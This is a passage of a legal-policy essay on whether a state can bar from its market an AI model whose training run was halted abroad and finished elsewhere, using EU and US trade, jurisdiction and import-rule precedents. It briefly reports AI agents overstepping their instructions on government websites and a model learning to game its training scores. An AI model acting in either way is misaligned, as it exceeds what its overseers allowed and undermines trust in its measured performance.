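# Market-access conditions as a way to regulate AI training abroad

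## A training run halted in one country and finished in another

A market-access condition lets a product or firm into a domestic market only if it meets a stated requirement. Most of these conditions concern the product itself, such as whether a toy contains lead or how well a car brakes. Others, called process conditions, concern how someone abroad made the product, even if it looks and works like any other. For an AI model, a process condition would concern how it was trained. A government that objects to a training run in another country has few other ways to influence it.

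In a hypothetical case, a developer in state A starts training a model there on a planned budget of 10^27 arithmetic operations. When the run has used 60 per cent of that budget, a public authority in A orders the developer to stop. The developer copies the latest saved version of the model to a data centre in state C, whose government has no objection, and completes the remaining 40 per cent there. State B was not involved, but its government thinks A was right and wants to act. The run in A is a halted run, and its continuation in C is a relocated run. C is the host state, and B is the barring state if it refuses to admit the finished model.

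The case is hypothetical, and under present law A would struggle even to order the halt. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Those seven cover a system in operation, a service, someone's use of it, or a model's presence on the market, but none covers a training run. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down training runs as well as finished models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, deals with models already in use. A would therefore need to pass a new statute or stretch a general emergency power.

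Still, most parts of the story exist separately. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). That order covered access to finished models. Pauses in training have come from companies. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian news item *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* describes OpenAI suspending training of its newest models after its agents overstepped their instructions on US government websites. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let an international body order a pause in a training run until it judged the run safe to continue.

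### What the developer takes to C

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total as a key determinant of what a large model can do. Regulators have set thresholds on the same total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists a European threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and an American reporting threshold of 10^26, which the United States has since revoked. The run in the example has already used sixty times the European threshold when A stops it, and would use a hundred times the threshold by the end. The unfinished model is very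 likely usable as it stands.

Operation counts are a rougher guide to capability than they used to be, because a developer can also increase capability after training by letting the model reason for longer or try a question many times. Ansari illustrates this with an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass and perhaps 10^24 in one that works this way. If A halts a training run at 60 per cent, the developer might make up some of the shortfall with these methods and never go to C.

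If it does go, it takes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from part-way through the run. Developers save checkpoints routinely so that they don't lose months of work to a hardware failure and can go back when training goes wrong. Perez records that Anthropic rolled back part of one model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to game its scoring. A checkpoint is small given the resources needed to produce it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second line can move in under a quarter of an hour. A checkpoint meant for resuming a run also holds some of the training software's running figures and may be several times larger, in which case moving it would take an hour or so.

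The hardware is much harder to move, which limits the countries that could serve as C. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running one takes only a handful. In the example, 4 × 10^26 operations remain. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would finish in about 46 days, and one with 10,000 would need about fifteen months. So C must either have one of the world's larger data centres or host a developer willing to wait. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China, assumes that the states left outside would have much less capacity to develop such models, though still a significant amount. That seems a fair description of C today. It may not last, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given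 level of ability. The estimates that Barnett collects put the reduction at a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Customers seldom use the model that comes straight out of the big training run. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further, and far more briefly, on selected examples to give it a skill or a style. Other firms may fine-tune it again, merge it with another model, or train a new model on its answers. Each of these steps produces a derivative model, and B will have to decide how far down the chain of derivatives its bar should apply.

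How people access a model also matters to B. If they use it through an online interface, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can close such a service in hours, but closing it to only some users can be difficult. After the June 2026 order, according to Perez, Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. If the developer releases the weights openly, anyone who downloads them can run, alter and share them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer may also keep a model for internal use, for instance to help with its own AI research, in which case it needs no customers anywhere.

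### What B may do and where

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules, called prescriptive jurisdiction, from the power to enforce them. Making rules within a state's own borders is uncontroversial, and the American Restatement (Fourth), in an extract on the casebook site H2O, recognises a state's authority over persons, property and conduct there. Rules for conduct elsewhere need a justification. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) requires a sufficient connection between the state and the event abroad, and *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), by a group of European and Chinese lawyers, likewise looks for a "linking point". A has strong links, since the run began on its soil and the developer is presumably its own company. B's links are weaker. If B made it an offence for anyone, anywhere, to finish a run that A had halted, it would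 be legislating for foreigners in C. If B instead bans the sale of models from such runs within its borders, it regulates a domestic sale, although the lawfulness of that sale depends on what happened in A and C. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this territorial extension.

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to compel compliance, for example through police, inspectors and courts, and it generally ends at the state's border. The classic authority is the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer, the Lotus, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could not try him unless a rule of international law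 permitted it. The Court disagreed, but it also said that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it.

Although the judgment is old and passed only on the casting vote of the Court's president, Kamminga calls this rule about enforcement uncontroversial, and van Benthem and colleagues agree that it still holds. The Court also thought that states had "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws, at home, to acts abroad. Kamminga and van Benthem and colleagues all reject the broad reading of that passage, that states may do whatever no rule forbids, because in practice states give a legal basis when they legislate for conduct abroad and protest when others go too far. B can therefore treat the enforcement rule in Lotus as settled, but it cannot rely on the judgment for a broad freedom to regulate conduct abroad.

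B may not send inspectors into the data centre in C, seize the chips or the checkpoint, or arrest the engineers there unless C consents, case by case or by treaty. A government with no objection to the run has little reason to consent. In Lotus, Turkey made its arrest after the ship had come into port, which suggests that B can wait for the model or the company to arrive. B can forbid anyone to sell the model in B, data centres there to host it, and firms and public bodies there to use it. It can also collect a fine if the developer has an office, a bank account or a subsidiary there.

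Some measures don't clearly belong on either list. For example, B might order the developer's local office to hand over training records stored on a server in C. Van Benthem and colleagues describe states using their power over intermediaries at home to obtain data held abroad, and leave open whether such an order counts as enforcement on foreign territory. The answer matters to B because the records may be its best evidence of where a model came from.

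### What a bar is supposed to achieve

Whether B should adopt a bar depends on whether the bar would be lawful, whether B could apply it, and whether it would change what anyone does abroad. To be lawful, it must comply with both the rules on jurisdiction and the trade agreements that B has signed. To apply it, B needs a definition of the barred models and some way to recognise them. Meeting one of these conditions does little to meet the others. B could have a clear legal right to exclude models it cannot identify, or could exclude every one of them without changing what the developer in C does.

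B may want to keep a dangerous model out of its own territory, or it may want the run in C to stop. A bar may achieve the first aim but not the second. Even if nobody in B can buy, host or use the model, the developer can still finish the run on schedule, then sell the model in C and any other country that allows it, or keep it for internal use.

How much the first aim is worth to B depends on why A halted the run. If A worried that the model would mislead the people who rely on it, for example with bad medical advice, then having no users in B protects B quite well. If A feared that the model could break into computer networks, a ban on sales protects B much less, since an attacker in C can attack B without access to its market. A ban is similarly weak against a model that could speed up the building of more dangerous successors, since that can happen entirely inside one company. If the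 model's weights are published, B is less protected even from misleading advice, because it can punish a firm that builds a product on the weights but will have trouble stopping a person from downloading them.

For the more dangerous kind of model, B has to stop the training run, and it has limited time to do so. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster of chips able to run it, and that a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted all copies, even if it had. On that view, a market bar that takes effect after the relocated run has finished comes too late for this model, though it may discourage the next developer. To influence the run, B has to announce its rule while the developer is still deciding whether to move the checkpoint, or at the latest while the developer still has to pay for much of the remaining 40 per cent.

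The two aims also require different evidence of success. B can check whether its companies are offering or using a barred model. Deterrence is harder to observe. If no developer ever tries to bring a relocated model into B's market, the threat may have kept developers from moving their runs, or there may have been no halted runs to move.

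## Territorial extension and extraterritorial jurisdiction

A ban in B on selling the relocated model is an example of what Joanne Scott calls territorial extension. She set out the idea in "Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law" (*American Journal of Comparative Law*, 2014). Much of the EU legislation she examined, on aviation, shipping, finance and other subjects, affects conduct outside Europe, and she asked how much of it was truly extraterritorial.

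### What triggers the rule

Scott begins with the trigger, the fact that brings a person or product under the rule. Under her definition, quoted in full in *Territorial extension and case law of the Court of Justice* (Sanchez-Graells, 2018), a measure is extraterritorial if it places duties on people who lack "a relevant territorial connection" to the state that made it. Territorial extension requires that the rule apply only where such a connection exists, and that officials' resulting decision be "shaped as a matter of law, by conduct or circumstances abroad".

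On this test, a law in B that made it an offence to finish a halted training run anywhere in the world would be extraterritorial, because it would bind an engineer in C who has never dealt with B. A ban on sales in B imposes no duty on that engineer and applies only when somebody offers the model there. An official in B has to find out what happened in A and C only after that offer is made.

Many domestic laws change behaviour abroad without involving territorial extension or extraterritorial jurisdiction. B might require every model on its market to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. An official in B would only have to test the model, and could ignore where and how it was trained. A developer in C could respond by training all its models differently, since a separate version for B costs money, and C's legislature might copy the rule. These consequences might be large, but they would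 be side effects of a domestic law. Casolari and Gatti (2022), in *The Application of EU Law Beyond Its Borders*, treat both reactions as ways in which EU standards spread, distinct from territorial extension.

The effects doctrine, a separate ground for regulating conduct abroad, lets a state apply its law to foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from the Transnational Litigation Blog, lists it alongside territory as one of six traditional bases for making rules. The usual example is competition law. Casolari and Gatti note that a company in a third country can fall under EU rules if it joins an anticompetitive agreement that takes effect in the EU. To apply the doctrine to the training run in C, B would have to show substantial effects in B from a model that does not exist yet, whereas territorial extension requires it to show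 only that someone is offering the finished model there.

Scott found that the EU very rarely passes laws that are extraterritorial in her sense, but often uses territorial extension. Casolari and Gatti report a similar picture from the studies in their collection. The main exception they report is criminal law, where EU measures routinely have member states prosecute their own nationals for crimes abroad. The finding partly reflects the definition, because nearly every import rule is territorial if bringing a product to market counts as a territorial connection. Sanchez-Graells criticises the concept on this point, as he sees no bright line between legitimate territorial extension and extraterritoriality where the connection is tenuous and the aim is to change standards worldwide.

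In a second article, *The new EU 'extraterritoriality'* (2014), Scott examined harder cases. EU law traditionally applies because of someone's conduct, nationality or presence, but some financial legislation has newer triggers. A 2012 regulation on derivatives, for instance, can apply to a contract between two firms outside the EU if the contract has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect inside the EU, or if applying the regulation is necessary to prevent evasion. Scott thought it unclear whether the territorial principle covers such laws. An evasion trigger might appeal to B but would fit its case poorly, because a developer that moves a run to C would be evading A's order, and B has no order of its own to protect.

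Rules of this kind also differ in how much foreign conduct officials must examine. Scott distinguishes several levels, among them the transaction, the firm and the country. The EU's Timber Regulation works at the level of the transaction. *Whither Territoriality* (Ryngaert 2015) describes it as aiming to keep illegally harvested timber off the EU market, so officials ask about the wood an importer is selling. Procurement rules can work at the level of the firm, for example when a public authority turns down a bidder over environmental damage in a remote place. At the level of the country, the EU's 1995 data protection directive let the European Commission prohibit transfers of personal data to any state without adequate protection. B could similarly exclude the relocated model, everything its developer sells, or every model trained in C until C changes its law.

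### The argument from control over entry

The case for treating all such rules as territorial has three premises:

1. A state may control what enters its market.
2. It may choose the conditions on which it allows entry.
3. A condition of entry commands nobody abroad, because anyone who dislikes it can stay away.

If they hold, a rule that only sets conditions for market entry is an exercise of territorial jurisdiction, even when those conditions concern conduct in another country.

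The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted an argument of this form in December 2011, in *Air Transport Association of America and Others*. An EU directive had extended the Union's emissions trading scheme to aviation from January 2012. Airlines had to surrender allowances, which are tradable permits to emit greenhouse gases, for every flight that left or reached an EU airport. The number of allowances depended on fuel consumption over the whole flight, so an airline flying from San Francisco to London had to account for fuel burned over North America and the Atlantic.

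An American airline association and several airlines challenged the directive in the English courts, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. They relied on a state's exclusive sovereignty over its airspace, the rule that no state may claim the high seas, and the freedom to fly over them. The Court held that an aircraft standing at an airport in the EU is under the "unlimited jurisdiction" of the member state and the Union. The scheme covers operators only if they choose to fly routes that start or end in the EU, so it does not apply to aircraft that merely cross European airspace.

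Counting the emissions of the whole flight did not change the Court's conclusion. The Court said the EU could allow a commercial activity on its territory only if operators met its environmental criteria, "in particular" where its objectives followed from an international agreement, such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It added that pollution reaching the territory of the member states may come from events that happen partly elsewhere.

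B would find the reasoning helpful, but the judgment carries less weight than its confident language suggests. The Court held that customary international law is less precise than a treaty, so it checked only for manifest errors by the EU's institutions and decided that the EU's view of its own powers was not plainly wrong. It was also an EU court judging EU legislation, and other governments had no duty to agree.

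### Whether the choice to stay away is real

The first premise is secure under customary law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice observed that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to. Most states have signed such treaties, which may forbid market-access conditions that customary law permits.

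The second premise is harder to defend without limits. Marzal (2024), in *The territorial reach of European Union law*, objects that the Court of Justice bases a law's reach on the importance of its objective. In the aviation case the objective was a high level of environmental protection, which emissions anywhere can affect. An objective like this has no geographical limit. The only remaining limit is international law's rule against extraterritoriality, and Marzal repeats the criticism that this rule is lax enough to help the EU extend its law. He would prefer judges to ask which relationships belong to the EU's own community.

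The Court does not always extend a law as far as its objective would allow. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), it considered whether a person's right to have links removed from search results covers every version of a search engine worldwide. Marzal points out that worldwide removal would have fully met the objective of data protection, but the Court held that the legislature had not required it. According to *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*, member states remained free to order it. B's legislature faces a temptation to extend its AI rules as far as their objective allows. If the stated purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous models, any condition will seem to serve it. A narrower purpose, such as protecting people in B who use the model, would let a court see where the rule ends.

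Ryngaert objects to the third premise. He calls the territorial link a "hook" and argues that the EU relies on territory only nominally when it uses market access to change conduct elsewhere. An airline is legally free to avoid European airports, but he thinks the market is so important that it hardly has that choice economically. It then has to follow the strictest law among the places it serves, and the EU's rule displaces those of states with an equal or stronger connection to the flight. If every large market did this, territory would no longer serve its purpose of dividing authority between states.

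He is right about the economics, but economic pressure alone can't make a rule improper. Every product standard in a large market puts pressure on foreign companies, including rules on brakes and lead paint that nobody calls extraterritorial. It matters more whether the condition concerns conduct that another state also regulates, because a company may then receive opposite orders. In 2012, after the aviation judgment, the US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to take part in the EU scheme. Ryngaert notes that regulators do not always accept a foreign legal duty as an excuse. C could put the developer in the same position by ordering it to complete the run, perhaps because C's government had paid for part of it.

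If B's market is small, developers can realistically stay away, which makes Ryngaert's objection much weaker. But the bar then also puts much less pressure on developers, so the third premise is most convincing for states that have little influence over them.

### Pressure on the host state

A bar puts pressure on C's government as well as on the developer. International law forbids a state to intervene in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, and *Nicaragua* is the leading case. The United States had armed and trained rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It had also stopped economic aid in 1981, later cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent, and imposed a general trade embargo in May 1985. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures were also unlawful intervention.

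The Court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over a choice that belongs to the other state, such as the choice of its political or economic system. Support for the rebels met this definition. The Court said only that it could not regard the economic measures as a breach of the principle. It still found the embargo unlawful, because it violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

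Whether to permit a training run is plausibly a choice for C to make, so B's bar may well meet the first element. B has a stronger case on the second. If a general embargo by the United States on a small and poor neighbour did not breach the principle, a refusal to admit one AI model is most unlikely to. The precedent is weak, though, because the Court gave almost no reasons and confined its finding to the measures before it. A court could still hold that some other economic measure is coercive. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations condemns economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. B would come closer to such coercion if it closed its market to all of C's exports until C's government stopped the run.

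### Giving way to the other state

Scott's defence of territorial extension depends partly on the EU's safeguards against jurisdictional over-reach, which she calls "safety valves" in *The new EU ‘extraterritoriality’*. *EU climate change unilateralism* (2011), which she wrote with Lavanya Rajamani, describes one that allows the EU to waive its climate law for activity abroad if adequate regulation exists internationally or in the other state. The aviation directive, for example, let the Commission exempt incoming flights from a country with its own measures. A state can then keep control by regulating the problem in its own way, although the EU still judges whether its measures are good enough.

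Ryngaert argues against nominal territoriality but accepts much of this defence. He points out that the Timber Regulation defines illegal timber by the law of the country where the trees grew, so the EU can claim to be enforcing that country's rules. He also suggests that a state with a weak territorial link may be acting for everyone when it protects a global public good, such as a stable climate, after international negotiations have failed. The aviation directive followed years of stalled talks in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

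Ryngaert does not treat either reply as complete. A government with rainforest may have little interest in enforcing its forestry law and may not welcome the EU's help. It could also repeal the law, which would leave the EU nothing to enforce. In aviation, the EU faced a dispute even though it was acting for the common good. By the time Ryngaert was writing, it had suspended its aviation measure in the hope of an agreement at the aviation agency.

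B can use these replies only in part. Like the Timber Regulation, its bar would depend on a foreign authority's decision, here A's order to stop. But illegal loggers break the law of the place where they fell the trees, whereas the developer finishes the run in C, which allows it, so B would be deferring to A against C. B also can't cite a treaty comparable to the Kyoto Protocol, since the one that would let an international body pause a training run is only a draft. B could say that it is protecting the world from a dangerous model, but C's government may honestly disagree about the danger.

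B therefore needs a safeguard more than the EU did. One version would lift the bar if A withdrew its order, or if an authority in C, applying comparably strict rules, examined the risk that worried A and found the run acceptable. C could then contest the bar on the merits. But C could also set up an authority that approves everything, so B would have to judge the quality of the examination, and C may resent that as much as the bar.

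### How closely the condition must relate to the product

The aviation case concerned emissions from the same flight that landed in Europe. Two other cases help show how indirect the connection between foreign conduct and a domestic sale can be.

*European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients v Secretary of State* (2016) also came to the Court of Justice from England. An EU regulation prohibits the sale of cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". Three members of a trade association had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that products containing them could be sold in China and Japan. The association wanted to know whether the companies would face criminal penalties for putting such products on the British market. It argued that they had tested to satisfy foreign law, not to meet the requirements of the EU regulation.

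In his advisory opinion on C-592/14, Advocate General Bobek proposed that a product should not be barred from the EU market merely because it was tested on animals abroad for foreign regulators. The Court's answer depended on how a company uses the results. A company must produce a safety report before selling a cosmetic in the EU. If that report relies on data from the animal tests, the ban can apply, even if the tests took place abroad and another country required them. According to the Court's press release, *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016), the judges reasoned that companies could otherwise get round the ban by testing outside the EU, which would seriously compromise the aim of promoting alternatives to animal testing.

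The Court thus accepted that conduct abroad can make a product unsaleable in the EU even if foreign law allowed or required that conduct. But it required a specific connection between the conduct and the sale. The regulation also requires companies to keep a file that includes any animal tests they carried out for foreign authorities, so a test can be on file without barring the product from sale. A company that tests an ingredient on animals for the Chinese market can still sell the product in the EU if it proves the ingredient's safety there by other means.

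*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the US Supreme Court decided in May 2023, concerned a looser connection. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their immediate offspring. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the pork sold in the United States, and almost all of it comes from other states. Meat from one pig goes to buyers in many places, so producers argued that California was in practice deciding how farmers in Iowa and elsewhere must keep their animals. They asked the Court to hold that the US Constitution almost always forbids state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state.

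All nine justices refused to recognise such a rule. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, explained that the older cases which seemed to support it involved states favouring their own businesses, for instance by tying local prices to prices elsewhere. The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated farmers inside and outside California alike. He also observed that many state laws affect behaviour beyond the state's borders, so the proposed rule would endanger far more laws than Proposition 12. A company that chooses to sell in several states normally has to obey the laws of each.

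The justices agreed unanimously that practical effects outside a state do not automatically invalidate its law. By five votes to four, they rejected the separate claim that this law was invalid because it burdened trade between the states too heavily. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she did not think a court could weigh the cost to farmers against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

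*Ross* concerns states within one federation, which share a constitution, a congress that can overrule them and a duty not to discriminate against one another's trade. B and C share none of these unless they agree to them by treaty. The case shows that a court outside the EU, applying a different body of law, also declined to treat a sales ban as a command to producers elsewhere, but it does not establish what customary international law allows B to do.

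The case is also useful to B in a narrower way, because California applied a process condition one generation after the conduct to which it objected. Much of the pork that Proposition 12 excludes comes from pigs that were never kept in cramped pens themselves but whose mothers were. B would do something similar if it excluded a model that another firm had made by fine-tuning the relocated one.

### A bar on the model

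If B bars only the relocated model, the three judgments support the bar. It applies when the model is offered in B, and the conduct in C concerns the product on offer. The run in C produced the model's weights, so the connection is closer than in the cosmetics case, where the ingredient would have been the same without the animal tests. As in the aviation case, B would take account of a whole process that took place partly abroad, and the developer could avoid B's law by selling elsewhere.

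The Court of Justice emphasised that the aircraft was physically on European soil, whereas a customer in B may use a model while its weights remain on a server in C. B then has to rely on the offer of a service to people in its territory, which is a familiar basis for jurisdiction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, applies to companies abroad that process personal data when offering goods or services to people in the Union. This connection is still somewhat weaker than physical presence. If the company accepts no customers from B and someone there reaches the service by disguising their location, the company has hardly chosen to enter B's market.

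B would strengthen its position by applying the same rule to its own developers and by citing a risk from the model's use in B, such as harmful medical advice. If B instead cites the risk that the model might help attackers break into networks, the rule is still territorial in Scott's sense, but the justification is weaker because a ban on sales in B does little to stop attackers elsewhere.

### A bar on everything the developer sells

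A wider bar would stop the developer from selling anything in B, including older models that it trained lawfully and that no authority has questioned. Under Scott's definition, this is still territorial extension, because the developer has a territorial connection through its business in B and officials decide whether it may continue by looking at conduct in C. Her test therefore gives the same result for both bars, although they impose very different burdens on the developer.

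The judgments give the wider bar little support. An airline with one daily flight to Paris had to surrender allowances for that flight but not for its flights between Chicago and Denver. A cosmetics company could still sell products whose safety it had proved without the forbidden data, and a farmer who kept some pigs in small pens could still sell meat from the rest in California. In all three cases, the business could satisfy the rule by changing what it brought into the market. Under the wider bar, the developer would have to give up the training run in C even if it never meant to offer the resulting model in B. The condition would then come close to an order about what the developer may do in C, and the third premise of the argument from control over entry would be hard to defend.

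States have objected to laws of this kind before. In 1996 the EU adopted a regulation to protect European companies from American sanctions laws that penalised foreign firms for doing business with Cuba or Iran. The American measures worked partly by denying foreign firms benefits inside the United States, so they too had a territorial element. The EU nonetheless called them extraterritorial and forbade European companies to comply. Casolari and Gatti cite the regulation as an example of the traditional view that such laws are inconsistent with territorial sovereignty. The EU's 1996 position is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of territorial extension, and C could cite it against B.

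None of this makes the wider bar plainly unlawful. *Nicaragua* suggests that it would not count as unlawful intervention, since the Court found that an embargo on a whole country did not. B might also invoke the effects doctrine if it had evidence that the run in C threatened its own networks or people. B could also treat the bar as a judgment about the developer's reliability. Financial regulators commonly refuse licences to firms whose record suggests that they will not obey the rules, and B could argue that a developer which moved a run abroad to escape a safety order might mislead B's own regulator too. This argument concerns the developer's conduct in B, and it would support a temporary exclusion or closer supervision better than a permanent ban.

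The wider bar, on all the developer's products, is more likely to influence the training run in C because it threatens income that the developer already earns in B. A bar on the relocated model alone would not reduce that income if the developer plans to keep the model for internal use. However, B has a weaker claim to be regulating only its own territory when it imposes the wider bar.

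## Import rules that depend on how goods were made

Several governments already have import rules that depend on events in another country. They have had to decide which facts abroad matter, who must prove them, how to check the proof, and what happens to goods that fail, and B would have to do the same. The European Union bans commodities grown on recently cleared forest land, and it charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and some other materials. The United States presumes that goods from one region of China involve forced labour. All three are process conditions, because they can treat identical goods differently, as with soya from cleared land and soya from an old field.

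### The EU's ban on goods from cleared forest

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), usually called the Deforestation Regulation, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, as well as listed products made from them, such as chocolate, tyres and beef. A company may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if they are "deforestation-free", they were produced in compliance with the laws of the country of production, and the company has filed a due diligence statement.

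A commodity is deforestation-free if it comes from land that has not changed from forest to farmland since 31 December 2020. Forest means more than half a hectare of land with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover of more than 10 per cent. The rule applies even if the landowner had a permit to clear the trees. The cut-off date is more than two years before the EU adopted the regulation in May 2023, so nobody could gain by clearing land quickly while legislators were still debating.

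The operator, the company that first places the product on the EU market, must prove all this. If that company is foreign, the first business based in the EU to supply the product also counts as an operator, so European authorities can always reach somebody. The operator must collect the dates of production and the coordinates of every plot of land involved, to six decimal places. For most plots larger than four hectares it needs the whole outline, and for cattle it needs every holding where the animals lived. Any deforestation on a plot after the cut-off date disqualifies everything grown there. If a shipload of soya mixes beans from hundreds of farms, the operator must list them all.

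The operator then assesses the risk that the goods break the rules, considering factors such as corruption, forged documents and the chance that a supplier has mixed in beans of unknown origin. It may sell the goods only if the risk is nil or negligible. An operator that can't obtain the coordinates can't sell the goods, even if the land has not been deforested.

National authorities carry out their checks in their own countries, where they can examine the operator's records, use chemical or DNA analysis to find out where timber grew, and compare the coordinates with satellite images. They may also audit farms outside the EU, "provided that such third countries agree". This condition applies the rule about enforcement from the Lotus case.

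Each year, the authorities must check 1 per cent of operators dealing in goods produced in low-risk countries, 3 per cent for standard-risk countries and 9 per cent for high-risk ones. The European Commission's first list, in May 2025, classed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high-risk. Operators buying from a low-risk country can normally skip the risk assessment, and Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reports that Australia is low-risk. The standard is the same for every country, so beef from newly cleared Australian land is still barred. The regulation also requires authorities to act immediately if they learn of a risk that traders are sending goods from riskier countries through safer ones for processing.

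If goods do not comply, the authorities can seize them, stop their sale or order a recall. Each member state must set its maximum fine for companies at 4 per cent or more of their annual turnover in the EU. For serious or repeated infringements, the penalties must include a temporary ban on trading in the commodities concerned. This ban resembles the wider bar on everything a developer sells, but it is temporary and punishes a company for breaking the EU's rules inside the EU.

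### Two postponements and a narrower law

None of this applies yet. It was originally due to start in December 2024, and the EU first delayed it by a year. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), industry and Brazil, Indonesia and the United States still opposed it after the delay, saying that compliance would be costly and hurt their exports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) then set the current start dates of 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. One reason it gives is that the computer system for due diligence statements faced much heavier traffic than the Commission had expected.

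The same amendment cut the paperwork. A chocolate maker that buys cocoa already covered by another company's statement no longer has to file its own or confirm that the other company did its work properly. Small farmers in low-risk countries who sell their own produce on the EU market can make a single declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates. The EU also postponed an electronic link between the system and national customs offices from June 2028 to December 2029. Until that link exists, customs officers will not automatically hold shipments that the system flags as high-risk, and will have to rely on other authorities to alert them.

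The list of products has also changed. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission adopted a measure that removes hides and leather and, from 30 December 2027, adds soluble coffee. The EU will then bar beef from cattle raised on cleared land but allow leather from the same animals. B will face the same kind of choice about derivative models, and it should expect the companies that use them to lobby for exemptions.

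By autumn 2026 a third postponement looked unlikely, and concern had shifted to enforcement. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) singled out the palm oil industry, while Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) began a series on where companies were falling short, including soya traders in Brazil and cocoa companies in Ghana. Mongabay (2026) reported that some European timber buyers had already dropped Indonesian suppliers linked to deforestation, but trade data for 2025 showed that high-risk imports continued.

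An Indonesian vice-minister has said that Indonesian law prohibits providing the sustainability data that exporters need for the EU, according to Argus Media. If the government enforces that view, an honest palm oil producer may be unable to prove that its land was never forest.

### The EU's charge on carbon

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) admits goods regardless of how much carbon their production emitted, but makes the importer pay for those emissions. Steelmakers in the EU need allowances for their emissions under the emissions trading scheme. A company could avoid that cost by making its steel in a country with weaker climate policy and shipping it back, and S&P Global says the mechanism is meant to prevent such moves. This makes CBAM the closest of the three regimes to B's problem, which also begins with a company moving production to escape a rule. The charge has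 applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity.

CBAM is based on the quantity of embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making the goods and certain materials that went into them. The Luxembourg government's *CBAM certificates and price* explains that for cement and fertilisers this includes indirect emissions, which come from generating the electricity a plant uses, but for iron, steel and aluminium it does not.

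An importer that brings in more than 50 tonnes a year of most of these goods must register as an authorised declarant, report the emissions from making them, and surrender one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, after deductions. The importer can use the foreign plant's actual figures if an accredited verifier has checked them. The verifier enters the plant with the owner's permission, so the EU needs no power to inspect it.

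Without verified emissions figures, the importer has to use a default value, which the EU sets for each product and country of origin. For steel, the EU then adds a mark-up of 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028. A plant with average emissions therefore saves its customers money by having its emissions verified. A plant with very high emissions may do better by leaving them unverified and letting importers use the default.

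The price of a CBAM certificate follows the auction price of EU allowances. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for imports in the first quarter of 2026. SteelOrbis reports €75.28 for the second quarter, and a later headline of its gives a rise to €82.32 for the third.

### A tonne of steel

EU steelmakers still get many of their emissions allowances free, up to a benchmark for each product. Charging importers for every tonne of carbon dioxide would treat them worse than local producers, so the EU deducts a corresponding amount from what importers owe. In 2026 the deduction is 97.5 per cent of the benchmark. It shrinks each year as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own industry, and reaches zero in 2034.

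Take a tonne of steel powder from China imported in the first quarter of 2026, for which the Luxembourg government gives a benchmark of 1.288 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose that making it released 2 tonnes. (The emissions figures here are invented, the benchmark stays the same throughout, and the sum ignores a general correction factor that can reduce free allocation.)

1. The deduction for free allowances is 0.975 × 1.288, or about 1.256 tonnes.
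2. The importer owes certificates for the rest, 2 − 1.256 = 0.744 tonnes.
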